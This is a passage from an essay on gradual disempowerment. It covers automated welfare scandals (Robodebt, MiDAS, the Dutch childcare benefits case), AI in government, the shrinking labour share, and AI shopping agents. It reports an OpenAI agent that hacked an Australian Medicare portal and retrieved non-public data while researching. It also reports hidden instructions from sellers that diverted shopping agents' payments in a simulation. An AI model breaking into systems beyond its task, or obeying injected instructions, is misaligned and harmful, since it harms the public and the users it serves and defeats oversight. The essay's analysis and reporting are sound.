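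A second parliamentary inquiry reported in 2024. According to the Dutch government's response, the inquiry's main conclusion was that the executive, the courts and parliament had all been blind to people and the law. The inquiry also warned that the underlying patterns remained and could produce another scandal.

### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency switched to MiDAS, a system that could accuse people of fraud and penalize them without any official looking at the case. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread people's earnings evenly across weeks, including weeks when they hadn't worked. It also sent questions to online accounts that people no longer checked and treated a failure to reply as evidence of guilt. The penalty could be four times the supposed overpayment, and the state took money from people's wages and tax refunds.

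MiDAS wrongly accused roughly 40,000 people of fraud. Lawyers who represented the unemployed noticed the pattern, local journalists reported it, and claimants sued in federal court in April 2015. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings later that year, about two years after it started.

Governor Rick Snyder won re-election in November 2014, before most voters could have heard of the problem. He couldn't run again in 2018, and the other party won, but the state kept fighting a separate lawsuit for damages. It agreed to pay $20 million in October 2022, three months after Michigan's highest court ruled that the victims could seek compensation.

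No election stopped the program in any of the three cases. Lawyers, courts, journalists and a few persistent politicians did most of the correcting. Elections helped indirectly, by putting opposition politicians in parliament and, in Australia, by bringing in a government that wanted to investigate its predecessor.

### Who is to blame

The threat of losing office restrains politicians only if voters can trace failures to what those politicians did. Even judges struggled to do this with Robodebt. The judge who approved the first settlement in 2021 found little evidence that anyone had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy.

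The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), published eleven years after the Cabinet decision, reached a different conclusion about two of the six people it investigated. It found that one official had misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal and another had misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Morrison. It didn't refer anyone for prosecution, partly because key admissions from its investigation weren't admissible in criminal court.

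People hid the truth about Robodebt, which they could have done without a computer, but automation made it harder for victims to see what had gone wrong. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation, so someone with a false debt couldn't easily tell whether the mistake came from an employer, an official or the formula.

### Officials who might have objected

Before Robodebt, an official who saw that a student had been out of work for half the year could drop the case. Kulveit and colleagues worry about losing this kind of discretion, which restrains a government much as the possibility that soldiers will refuse to fire does. Robodebt's savings depended on removing officials from most cases, and Michigan's agency cut about a third of its staff around the time it introduced MiDAS.

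But officials are an unreliable safeguard. Colleen Taylor, who worked on Robodebt cases, warned her superiors that the system was raising false debts, but they didn't stop it. In the Netherlands, officials handled cases throughout the childcare benefits scandal, and many treated parents harshly. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax authority, wrote in a 2017 memo that it had wronged parents and should compensate them, but the memo had no effect for years. Still, both women could later tell investigators what they had seen. A government that automates a whole office loses people who might have refused to carry out bad decisions, and who could have testified about them later.

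Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, fears that governments would lose the skills needed to take decisions back from AI. In Sahoo's simulations, this loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to challenge decisions. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, so they aren't much use as forecasts. Robodebt is a small counterexample, since its online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff. But that was only a few years after the switch to automation, when plenty of people still knew how to do the work.

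### Three years at 20,000 a week

Elections come every few years, however fast the government works. SBS News' *Welfare crackdown nets $4.5m a day* reported that the department had gone from 20,000 compliance cases a year to 20,000 a week. The Royal Commission's overview gives the same numbers, but it compares the roughly 20,000 files that officials had reviewed each year with the 20,000 letters that the new system sent each week, not all of which led to a debt.

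Over a three-year parliamentary term, the old pace would produce 60,000 cases and the new one

20,000 × 52 × 3 = 3.12 million

If one case in ten were wrong, the number of people harmed before the next election would rise from 6,000 to 312,000. Voters would have to correct the mistake within three weeks to keep the number at 6,000.

Robodebt never reached 3 million cases, because the department paused the online system in January 2017 and didn't keep up that pace. Porter expected 1.7 million cases over four years, or about 8,200 a week. At that rate, there would still be nearly 1.3 million cases in three years, about 21 times as many as before.

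Speed can also help people notice a mistake. When the online system covered only about 1,000 people, few others heard about it, but it became national news within months once letters went out by the thousand. Most of the delay came afterwards, while officials defended the scheme and nobody forced them to test it in court. More frequent elections might not have helped much, since voters re-elected the government in 2019, more than two years after learning about the false debts.

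### Changing every decision at once

Once someone decides to fix a mistake, it can be easier to correct if software made it than if a large staff did. If 2,000 officials had each been averaging people's incomes, a minister would have had to retrain them all and search their files for victims. Robodebt used the same method everywhere, so a single decision could end it. The government promised refunds in May 2020, and by the following June it had repaid $707.9 million of the $751 million it had collected, although working out which debts to cancel was expensive. Dutch officials, however, were still assessing parents' claims one by one years after the cabinet resigned, partly because many parents had lost far more than money.

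Computer records can also make it easier to measure how often a system is wrong. Few governments know the error rate of their human officials as precisely as Michigan came to know that of MiDAS. The state reviewed about 22,000 fraud findings that MiDAS had made on its own and overturned 93% of them. It overturned 44% of about 22,600 findings in which an official had some part. The comparison suggests that human involvement reduced errors but still left far too many, although the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases.

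But somebody has to check the rules and know what to look for. Australia's Ombudsman examined Robodebt's rules and concluded that they matched the law, because officials had given him a false account of the legal advice. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and that the government consider a permanent body to audit automated decisions. Outside experts would have had a good chance of catching Robodebt's flaw, because by 2018 a legal scholar, Terry Carney, had explained what was wrong with income averaging. A system whose rules nobody had written down, such as a large language model, would be harder to audit.

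### AI in government offices

Governments have started giving such models official work. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed as a minister an AI system called Diella, which had begun that year as an assistant on the government's website. He promised that it would take over decisions about public contracts to stop corruption. Rama is legally responsible for Diella, so voters know whom to vote out. But if a contract goes to the wrong company, they still need to find out whether the fault lies with the model, the people who wrote its instructions or the officials who prepared the bids. In December 2025, an Albanian court put the head of the agency that developed Diella under house arrest while prosecutors investigated allegations of rigged tenders.

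Other governments want AI to help write the rules. The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that AI would help draft and revise its laws. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini draft regulations, and that the department's top lawyer had told staff the rules only needed to be "good enough". People still have to approve these rules, and Americans can usually comment on them first. But if a department can produce ten times as many drafts, its officials and the public will have less time to read each one.

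AI is also becoming more involved in decisions about individuals. In January 2026, the American government began a trial in six states in which companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, should cover certain treatments. The companies earn a share of the money they save, and a clinician must approve each refusal. Whether this protects patients depends on how carefully the clinicians review the cases. The Dutch officials who checked applications were also supposed to be a safeguard, but they knew only that the model had found a risk.

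Today's AI would probably not make Robodebt's mistake. A good model could read a student's payslips, see that she had worked for only half the year and point out that the law didn't allow averaging her income. It might also have warned the minister. But its remaining mistakes would be harder to spot. Anyone who understood averaging could see why Robodebt was wrong, whereas a language model can give a plausible reason for each bad decision, and the reasons may vary from person to person. Victims would then struggle to show that they had all suffered from the same fault.

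### A breach that nobody reported

Robodebt's victims at least got letters. In June 2026, an AI agent broke into an Australian government system, and nobody in the government knew. The agent belonged to OpenAI, which had asked it to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research agency, then hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, which in Australia is the public health insurance for everyone. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages released to parliament:

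- Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent got into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data.
- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach, after reviewing billions of agent runs.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an inbox that the agency responsible for Medicare kept for security tips from the public.
- The agency's staff found the email the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.
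- The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived.

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information. The company had wanted to finish investigating before giving a full account, but accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026). Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the company had taken far too long (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

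For almost twelve weeks, Australians couldn't have held anyone responsible for the breach, even if there had been an election in August, because neither they nor their government knew about it. Records of the agent's actions made it possible to discover the breach two months later, which supports the argument that software is easier to audit than people. But OpenAI owned the records, so it decided when to look at them and when to tell the government.

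Once the breach was public, politicians responded fairly quickly. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, a senator's request led to the release of the emails, and the breach strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. That law could require companies to report such breaches within days, but voters would still depend on companies to look for them.

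## Whose money will markets follow?

People influence markets in proportion to what they spend, and most can spend only because they earn wages. American workers already get an unusually small share of the country's income. Kulveit and colleagues put the labour share at around 60%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports 52.8% on a different measure. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) puts pay and benefits at 49.6% of gross domestic income, and says 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half. These figures measure different things, so they don't show a fall from 60% to 49.6%. The labour share also began falling long before anyone used AI agents.

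Consumer spending makes up around 70% of American GDP. The richest tenth account for almost half of that spending, the largest share since 1989, Κουσάκη (2026) reports in *Η οικονομία του 10%*. The economist Mark Zandi warns that well-off people's spending depends heavily on share prices (quoted in Pringle, 2026, *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy*). The spending gap between rich and poor might have started to narrow, though Liebergen (2026) notes in *The spending gap between wealthy and lower-income Americans may be narrowing* that poorer households may be spending on credit.

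Share ownership is even more unequal. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, puts the coefficient for American share ownership at well over 0.9. This implies that the richest tenth own at least three quarters of all shares. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares.

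### If wages disappeared

Suppose a country's total income is 100, and the lower nine-tenths of its people receive 60% of all wages and 20% of all income from capital, such as profits, interest and rent. If wages make up L of the 100, then

income of the lower nine-tenths = 0.6 × L + 0.2 × (100 − L)

| Labour share | Their wages | Their capital income | Their total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 36 | 8 | 44 |
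| 20 | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

When wages disappear, the share of the country's income going to people outside the top tenth falls by more than half, even though no AI owns anything and nobody has taken their savings. The average person in the top tenth goes from having about 11 times the income of the average person in the rest to having 36 times as much.

A tax could undo most of this. If the government takes 30% of capital income and pays it out equally, the lower nine-tenths keep 14 from their own capital and receive 27 from the government, for a total of 41, close to the 44 they had when people worked. But about two thirds of their spending money would then depend on a law that the next parliament could repeal, so their influence over markets would depend on their influence as voters.

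### What economists' models predict

The illustration holds total income fixed, but automation should make the economy grow. Workers can then get richer even as their share of income shrinks. Suppose total income doubles from 100 to 200 while the labour share falls from 60% to 40%. Total wages rise from 60 to 80. The bottom 90% receive 72 instead of 44, but their share of all income falls from 44% to 36%.

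Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate in *Resolving the automation paradox* that the falling labour share accounts for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019, and that further automation should raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries they studied. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), wages also rise while the labour share falls, because output grows faster than pay. These results give good reason to doubt that AI will soon make workers poorer, but not to expect that workers will keep their influence over what the economy produces.

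*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models work as tasks, from simple to complex, that machines gradually learn to do. In the model, wages may rise forever if there are always enough harder tasks left, but they collapse under full automation, when human abilities have a limit and machines reach it. Wages can also fall earlier if machines free up workers faster than investors build the equipment those workers would need for other jobs.

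*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes a version of this model in which full automation takes 20 years. Wages grow at first, then collapse before machines can do everything. Several years of rising pay would therefore be weak evidence that wages were safe.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages but not about workers' share of income. Once AI can do all the work that growth requires, a worker's pay depends on the computing power needed to replace them. Suppose replacing all workers would take 100 units. If the economy has 100 units of computing power, workers earn half of all income. If it has 9,900, they earn 1%, even if their pay hasn't changed.

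In Restrepo's model, total wages never fall below what they were before AI, because workers could always set up a community without AI and produce what they used to. Such a community would need land and energy, though, and would have to bid against data centres for them. Restrepo answers that wages and rents together would still rise, and that people own the land just as they own their labour. But higher rents would make tenants who own no land poorer. Even if total wages don't fall, some people's pay will drop overnight if AI learns new jobs in sudden jumps, while others will earn a large temporary premium because machines can't do their work yet.

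Who owns capital matters much more if most income comes from it. Today, investment by the rich tends to raise wages. A worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so as hammers pile up, workers become more valuable and hammers less so. Trammell argues that robots that need no workers would stop investment from raising wages in this way, and that income inequality would then approach wealth inequality. The American Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. The highest income Gini ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

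Even 0.75 could be too low, because people own different kinds of wealth. Real estate, typically a home, makes up about half of what the poorer half of Americans own, and an ordinary house in Kansas City doesn't help produce robots. The rich also tend to save more and earn higher returns. If a rich family's wealth grows by 12% a year and an ordinary family's by 8%, the ratio between them doubles about every 19 years.

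### Whether today's owners would own the new economy

People with shares today may not own what becomes valuable later. The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes this argument in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), comparing shareholders to landed aristocrats, as Duvenaud does. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and were better placed than anyone to make the huge investments that the factories, canals and railways of the Industrial Revolution needed. Yet within one or two centuries, they were minor players at best.

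Millidge offers several explanations. The aristocrats' wealth was in land, and the new fortunes came from factories, which they didn't understand. They also couldn't invest in everything, because many industrialists started with a small loan and grew by reinvesting their profits, so outsiders had little chance to buy in. Landlords knew what a field would yield and could charge a tenant farmer nearly all of the surplus, but they could only guess what a factory would earn. If a site was worth 100 to an industrialist and the landlord asked for 30, the other 70 could help pay for the next factory. Companies run by AI could build up capital in the same way while renting data centres from humans.

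Small losses of this kind compound. Suppose newcomers capture 1% of the new wealth in each round of growth, and each round is so large that earlier wealth hardly matters. The original owners' share falls to 99%, then to about 98%, and to half after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks existing owners probably capture less than half of new value. If they captured half in each round, the original owners would hold about 3% after five rounds.

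But the industrialists who got rich could own property, and Davidson doubts that AI systems will. Millidge's argument depends on AI systems being able to keep what they earn, and he himself advises preventing the emergence of AI populations that can trade and support themselves.

Readers of the LessWrong version, *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, disagreed about the history. Some said that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the survivors and leaves out the French royal family and the Qing dynasty. A more important objection was that aristocrats with the equivalent of loyal AI would have had better prospects. If they had owned 80% of the capital, and 80% of industrialists and workers had been completely devoted to enriching them, they would have found good investments as quickly as anyone else.

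Funds and AI advisers could do something similar for ordinary savers by moving their money into new industries. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a possible outcome in which everyone has an equally good adviser, so everyone earns the same return and each person's share of the world's wealth stays where it was when AI took over the work.

This is a good answer to the fear that humans as a group will lose their wealth, but it offers little reassurance to the lower nine-tenths in the illustration, who would stay at 20 out of 100. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, so even an excellent adviser would have no wealth to invest for them. Advisers are also limited to the investments open to their clients. Private companies, whose shares most people can't buy, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19%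 now. AI could make it easier to pool small savings and invest them in such companies, but Trammell expects the rich to keep some of their advantage.

### Machines buying from machines

Much of what companies sell already goes to other companies. Suppose a mine sells copper to a chipmaker for 20, the chipmaker sells chips to a data centre for 60, the data centre sells computing to a café chain for 80, and the café's customers pay 100 for coffee. The businesses have paid each other 160, more than the customers spent. But if people stopped buying coffee, the other orders would stop too, whether humans or AI agents placed them.

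Investment is less closely tied to what people want now, because a company that builds a data centre is betting on customers it may not have for years. The position paper *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, which urges governments to tax AI early, cites a White House estimate that AI investment raised American GDP by 1.3% in the first half of 2025. It compares this with railway investment in Britain during the Industrial Revolution. Most AI investors presumably still hope that people, or businesses that serve people, will eventually pay for the computing.

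Kulveit and colleagues worry about an economy devoted almost entirely to running AI, including vast calculations that no human understands or wants. The most obvious way this could happen is if AI systems had their own money. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood distinguish an economy where AI does most of the work but people still do most of the consuming from one where AI does most of both. *Position* treats the second as something that happens only in the most extreme forecasts.

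Most spending could go toward machines even if people owned everything. Suppose human owners consume 5 of every 100 they earn and reinvest the other 95 in chips, power stations and robots. Final demand still comes from humans, because the owners chose to invest and can change their minds, but people use very little of what the economy produces.

Trammell expects wealth to accumulate with whoever saves most, including trusts that stop heirs from spending quickly. American foundations usually have to spend 5% of their assets each year. If returns were 50% a year, a foundation could obey that rule and still grow enormously. Its spending would trace back to a human founder who might have died a century earlier and couldn't respond to anything that had happened since.

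### Taxing AI or sharing its ownership

The token tax is a fairly modest remedy. Tokens are the chunks of text, often parts of words, that language models read and write, and AI companies typically charge by the token. Under a 10% tax, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The tax would apply where the customer is, so countries without AI companies of their own would also get revenue.

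A company could cheat by reporting too few tokens. *Position* proposes that the cloud providers that run the models check the numbers against their own records. If that failed, they would charge a standard amount for each type of model, and as a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model produced its output. Only the inspections would work now, because the easier methods still face unsolved technical problems. Nobody has a good way to tax companies that run open models on their own computers. A small country might also face retaliation for imposing the tax, as European countries did when the United States threatened tariffs over their taxes on digital services.

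The bigger problem is that the tax covers only final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment, so a chatbot that one business sells to another is exempt. A shoe company could replace all its accountants with AI and pay nothing, while a student who used a chatbot for homework would pay. If people spent 5 of the country's 100 directly on AI services, a 10% tax would raise 0.5, compared with 30 from the tax on capital income. The token tax might help a government's budget, but as proposed it would do little to preserve ordinary people's share of spending.

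*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) cites Uwe Thümmel's finding that governments should subsidise robots while they are new and tax them once they become cheap and inequality widens.

Taxes on capital would raise far more, but capital can leave. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries. If one raises its tax, all new investment goes to the other. Trammell calculates that the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade at a 5% return, or in less than a year at a 100% return. Land can't leave, but natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, so taxing them wouldn't replace much wage income. Trammell concludes that countries would have to tax capital together. That would be hard, because a country that stayed out might attract enough investment to outgrow all the others.

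The public could own capital instead of taxing its owners. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a shared resource, like land, and distributing the returns. If a public fund owned 30% of all capital and paid out its income equally, the bottom 90% in the illustration would again have 41.

But a fund that pays out everything it earns will own a shrinking share of all capital if private owners reinvest. Suppose capital returns 10% a year, and private owners spend 2 points of that and reinvest 8. The fund's share would fall from 30% to about 17% after ten years and 8% after twenty. To keep its share, the fund would have to reinvest at the same rate as private owners, leaving only a fifth of its income to pay out. Households that lived on their dividends would also see their share shrink. A public fund therefore works best alongside a tax that slows the growth of the largest fortunes.

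Politicians would also control the fund's payments, and Alaska's governor has already halved that state's dividend. Davidson's plan to give each person a stake that they must keep invested avoids some of that risk, and it spreads ownership as well as income. It still requires a government that will hand out the stakes and protect them from richer or more powerful people.

Trammell thinks redistribution could become easier for voters to achieve, as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work, and many people consider inherited wealth less deserved than wages. But AI's owners would have far more to lose from a tax than employers do today, and more money to fight it with. If they blocked it, people without wages would also lose much of their influence as consumers.

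## Do AI shopping agents pass on what buyers want?

Even people with plenty of money would lose influence over markets if their AI agents spent their money on things they didn't want. An agent might do this because it misunderstands what its user wants, because sellers have worked out what makes it buy and offer that instead of a better product, or because the company that provides it steers purchases towards whatever earns the company the most. Producers can't easily tell these purchases from ones that buyers would have chosen themselves, so they make more of whatever sells.

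More capable models should misread buyers less often and may be harder for sellers to fool. But they won't stop a provider from putting its own interests first, because a more capable agent can also serve its provider better.

### How much people delegate

*AI Was Everywhere On Black Friday 2026, Except At The Checkout* (Manic, 2026) reports that more than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to choose what to buy, but AI agents placed only about one order in 6,150. The first figure is hard to trace to measured behaviour. The nearest match is a survey by the National Retail Federation, an American trade group, which found that 59% of shoppers planned to use AI that weekend (Bisaha, 2026, *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*). The federation's figure for the whole holiday season was about half, and 68% among the youngest adults (Zeller, 2026, *Half of holiday shoppers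 plan to use AI this season*). YouGov found only 34% for Black Friday and Cyber Monday (KPRC AM 950, 2026, *More Consumers Considering Using AI For Holiday Shopping*). All these survey figures are for what shoppers planned to do, and someone who asks a chatbot for gift ideas counts as using AI.

Stripe, a company that processes payments for online shops, recorded about $20 million of orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2026, the New York Times reported on 1 December. Over the same days in 2025, Stripe processed $40 billion of payments from all buyers (Landymore, 2026, *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*). The agents' orders were therefore worth about one dollar for every 2,000 that Stripe had processed the year before. These figures exclude purchases that don't go through Stripe.

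Agents' purchases are growing very fast from almost nothing. Stripe reported, in an announcement summarised in FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026), that agents' spending had reached up to 115 times its level on 1 September, a rate of over $1 billion a year. This implies that agents were spending tens of thousands of dollars a day on 1 September. Stripe's head of economic research called agent shopping "a three-month-old technology", and about 41% of the people who used agents over the Black Friday weekend had never done so before.

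For now, AI influences shopping mostly by giving advice. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for shopping, but only 23% trust it to handle a transaction. Wahba also cites the consulting firm Kearney's estimate that Amazon's shopping assistant brought in $12 billion of extra sales in 2025, about 2% of the company's business. PYMNTS's *Black Friday 2026* (2026) found that AI influenced where people shopped more than which products they bought. The choice of shop also affects producers, because a shop can sell only the products it stocks.

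### When the agent misreads its user

In autumn 2026, the payments company Visa tested 22 AI agents by having them shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Each agent made 15 shopping trips, and 57% of the trips ended with a purchase or suggestion that suited the shopper, Wahba reports. Many agents misunderstood what people wanted or didn't ask an important question, such as whether the television had to work for games. Visa hopes to process payments for such agents, so it had little reason to make them look bad.

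Agents can also replace people's varied tastes with a single one. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that showed eight real Amazon products at a time. They asked AI models to buy something good for a typical person, and varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit model 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some brands of stapler never sold.

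Suppose 100 people want a fitness watch. If they shopped for themselves, 40 would buy watch A, 35 would buy B and 25 would buy C. Instead, they all tell their agents only to find a good watch, and the agents all run on the same model, which tends to pick A. If A then sells 90, the makers of B and C will cut production, even though 60 of the 100 buyers would have chosen one of their watches. Users can prevent this by explaining what they want, but people delegate shopping partly to avoid that effort.

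The models also cared where a product appeared on the page. All three preferred the top row, but GPT-4.1 liked the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two in the middle, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. Allouah and colleagues estimated the size of these effects with a standard model of choice, in which the chance of buying a product is

e^(score of the product) / sum of e^(score) over all eight products

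For GPT-4.1, being in the top row added 1.045 to a product's score, and being in the first column rather than the last added 1.122. With eight identical products, it would therefore pick the top-left one about 37% of the time and the bottom-right one about 4%, compared with 12.5% each if position made no difference. Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced the bias. The bias remained when they received a plain list of product data instead of a web page, so it doesn't come from how the models process images.

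People also favour products near the top of a page, but a company can change millions of agents' choices overnight. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring products in the bottom row to favouring those in the top row, and sales shifted substantially between products. A model update could therefore cause demand for a manufacturer's product to collapse even if no customer's preferences had changed.

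In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulation published in November 2025, agents for 100 customers looked for restaurants and home repairs among 300 businesses, which had their own agents. The best models came close to the best possible result for customers when the search tool returned the right businesses. Most models did worse with more search results, partly because they still contacted only a few businesses. All the models tended to accept the first offer, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer.

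These experiments used models from 2025, now several generations old, and some of the mistakes were already disappearing. The newest models that Allouah and colleagues tested almost always obeyed an instruction to buy a certain colour or brand or to stay within a budget, though about 29% of the time Claude Sonnet 4 still failed to pick a product rated slightly higher than otherwise identical ones. Position bias is less likely to go away on its own. A model has to break ties between similar products somehow, and favouring the top left does the user almost no harm on any one purchase, so neither the user nor the developer has much reason to correct it. There is little published evidence on whether the strongest models of late 2026 still have this bias. Visa's test suggests that agents on sale in 2026 still often misread people, which is the more harmful fault for the person who wanted to play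 games.

### When sellers write for the agent

Allouah and colleagues also gave a seller an AI agent, which saw sales data for competing products and rewrote one product's description. A single rewrite produced a clear gain in a quarter of the experiments. On average, it raised the product's market share by 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on which model was buying. For a product that starts with an eighth of the market, a 5-point gain means 40% more sales with no improvement to the product.

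Some of these gains come from better information. A seller who adds that a lamp has a dimmer, which the old description left out, helps agents choose well. But sellers can also test descriptions on AI agents in a way that was never possible with people. They can rent the model that runs a popular shopping agent, show it a thousand versions of a description overnight and keep whichever sells best, without knowing why it works.

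The Magentic researchers tried cruder methods. Some businesses made up awards or customer counts, and others hid instructions to the customer's agent in their messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these attacks. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the hidden instructions diverted all of the customers' payments to the dishonest businesses. Resistance therefore depends on the model, and most users don't know which attacks their agent can withstand.

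### When sellers change their prices

Even a loyal agent that nobody fools changes what sellers do. Hotels, airlines and car hire firms often advertise a low price and make their profit on charges that customers overlook. If agents help some customers avoid those charges, firms may raise the advertised price, and people without agents then pay both the higher price and the charges. For example, if each customer pays $10 in avoidable charges and half of them stop paying those charges, the firm loses an average of $5 per customer and has to raise its price by $5 to make up for it.

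Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, tested this in a simulated car rental market. Language models played 200 customers, their assistants and six rental companies. Cars cost the companies $80 a day to provide but rented for about $70, and the companies made up the difference with two charges. One was a fuel charge that customers could avoid only by driving to a petrol station. The other was an optional package, already ticked in the contract, which an assistant could cancel online. Half of the customers received assistants. Huang and Xiao ran each market several times from the same starting point, sometimes letting the companies respond and sometimes freezing their terms, to separate the effect of the assistants from the effect of the companies' response.

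Assistants that could act for their users cut spending by $13.7 a day when companies kept their terms fixed, and by $8.7 after companies adapted. About $5.0 of the $8.7 came from lower bills. The other $3.7 came from people who would otherwise have failed to finish a booking and had to take taxis. Companies have no reason to oppose that part of the saving.

The companies raised their daily rates by about $4.4 but also cut or dropped the charges for everyone. As a result, people without assistants paid only $0.4 a day more, too little to distinguish from zero. A version of the market that used fixed rules instead of language models had predicted an increase of $3.6 a day.

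This result is encouraging but fragile. In the first ten of the thirty markets, people without assistants paid about $1.70 a day more, and this effect faded only when Huang and Xiao added the other twenty. The simulated customers also read the small print on about 82% of days, whereas field studies find that at most 1% of real shoppers open a software licence, and companies can hide more from people who don't read. The sellers' charging habits affected the result more than the assistants' skill did. When Huang and Xiao changed which model played the companies, or let pricing software set the charges, the effect on people without assistants ranged from losing money to saving it, depending on how much the companies had been earning from charges before the assistants arrived.

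Companies can also block assistants from carrying out customers' wishes. Assistants normally cancelled the unwanted package in time for 97% of rentals, compared with 36% for people on their own. When the company accepted cancellations only by phone, the assistants' rate fell to 13%. A law requiring online cancellation might therefore help these customers more than a better model would.

### Accurate advice, worse choices

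More honest information usually helps shoppers, but Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) show in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* that it can also hurt them. In their mathematical model, an AI assistant correctly picks the two best products for each shopper, who then chooses between them but pays too much attention to whatever stands out in the comparison.

Suppose a shopper can choose between laptop A, which is worth 100 to her and costs 50, and laptop C, which is worth 40 and costs 25. A is two and a half times as good for twice the price, so its quality stands out. She buys it and comes out 50 ahead. Now suppose an assistant finds laptop B on another site, worth 80 to her and priced at 32, and the competition lowers A's price to 48. The assistant correctly ranks A first, because A would leave her 52 ahead and B only 48. But A costs 50% more than B and is only 25% better, so now the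 price stands out. If that makes her count quality at only 70% of what it is really worth to her, A seems to leave her 22 ahead and B 24. She buys B and ends up 2 worse off than before she had an assistant.

Shoppers as a group can still gain in the same market, and an agent that simply buys the best product avoids the problem. But delegation can also raise prices in the model, because people who underrate quality hold down the price of good products, and an agent that values quality correctly will pay more for them. If the site sells only the two best products, prices for both can rise when agents take over. Guo and colleagues assume that sellers know how the AI chooses and that the AI knows exactly what every shopper wants. The second assumption is very generous given Visa's test, but it means the model shows what could go wrong even with an agent that never misreads anyone.

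### When the provider serves itself

In Guo and colleagues' model, a shopping site decides whether its AI only recommends products or also buys them, and which products the site sells itself. The site picks the arrangement that earns it the most commission, without ever making the AI lie. Shoppers can end up better or worse off than they would be without AI.

Real providers have more direct financial incentives to steer users toward buying. Meta's agent, Muse, is free to use, and Meta is counting on purchase fees to cover the cost of running it, according to Landymore. A provider that earns money only when users buy has no financial reason to have its agent recommend keeping an old phone another year. There is no public evidence that Muse pushes people to spend, but its users would struggle to tell if it did.

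A platform and its sellers can also harm shoppers together without an agreement. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, a simulation study from January 2026, models a platform that controls rankings and sellers that control descriptions, each learning separately to exploit the biases of AI shoppers. The combined harm was more than double what the two would have caused independently. Suppose 5% of agents would normally buy a poor product. A top ranking alone quadruples that share to 20%, and a manipulative description alone triples it to 15%. Together they raise it twelvefold, to 60%. That is an increase of 55 points, while the separate increases add up to 25. Competition law would be hard to use here because it mostly applies to agreements, and there isn't one. The result depends on simulated platforms and sellers that keep exploiting the biases, whereas a real platform might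 hold back for fear of losing customers.

Customers can punish a bad agent only if they notice that it is bad, and an experiment at Anthropic suggests they may not. In December 2025, the company had Claude agents trade personal belongings for 69 of its employees, each with $100 to spend. The agents interviewed their users, then haggled with each other on the office messaging system without asking for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard that the buyer already owned, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

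Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some employees got its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, and others got the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus agents made about two more deals per person. They got roughly $2.70 more per item when selling and paid about $2.45 less when buying, and the average price was around $20. Yet people with the weaker agent rated their deals equally fair. They had no way to see what a better agent would have got them. A provider that quietly kept a few percent for itself might go unnoticed for the same reason, at least until somebody compared many users' results.

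### What happened when machines took over share trading

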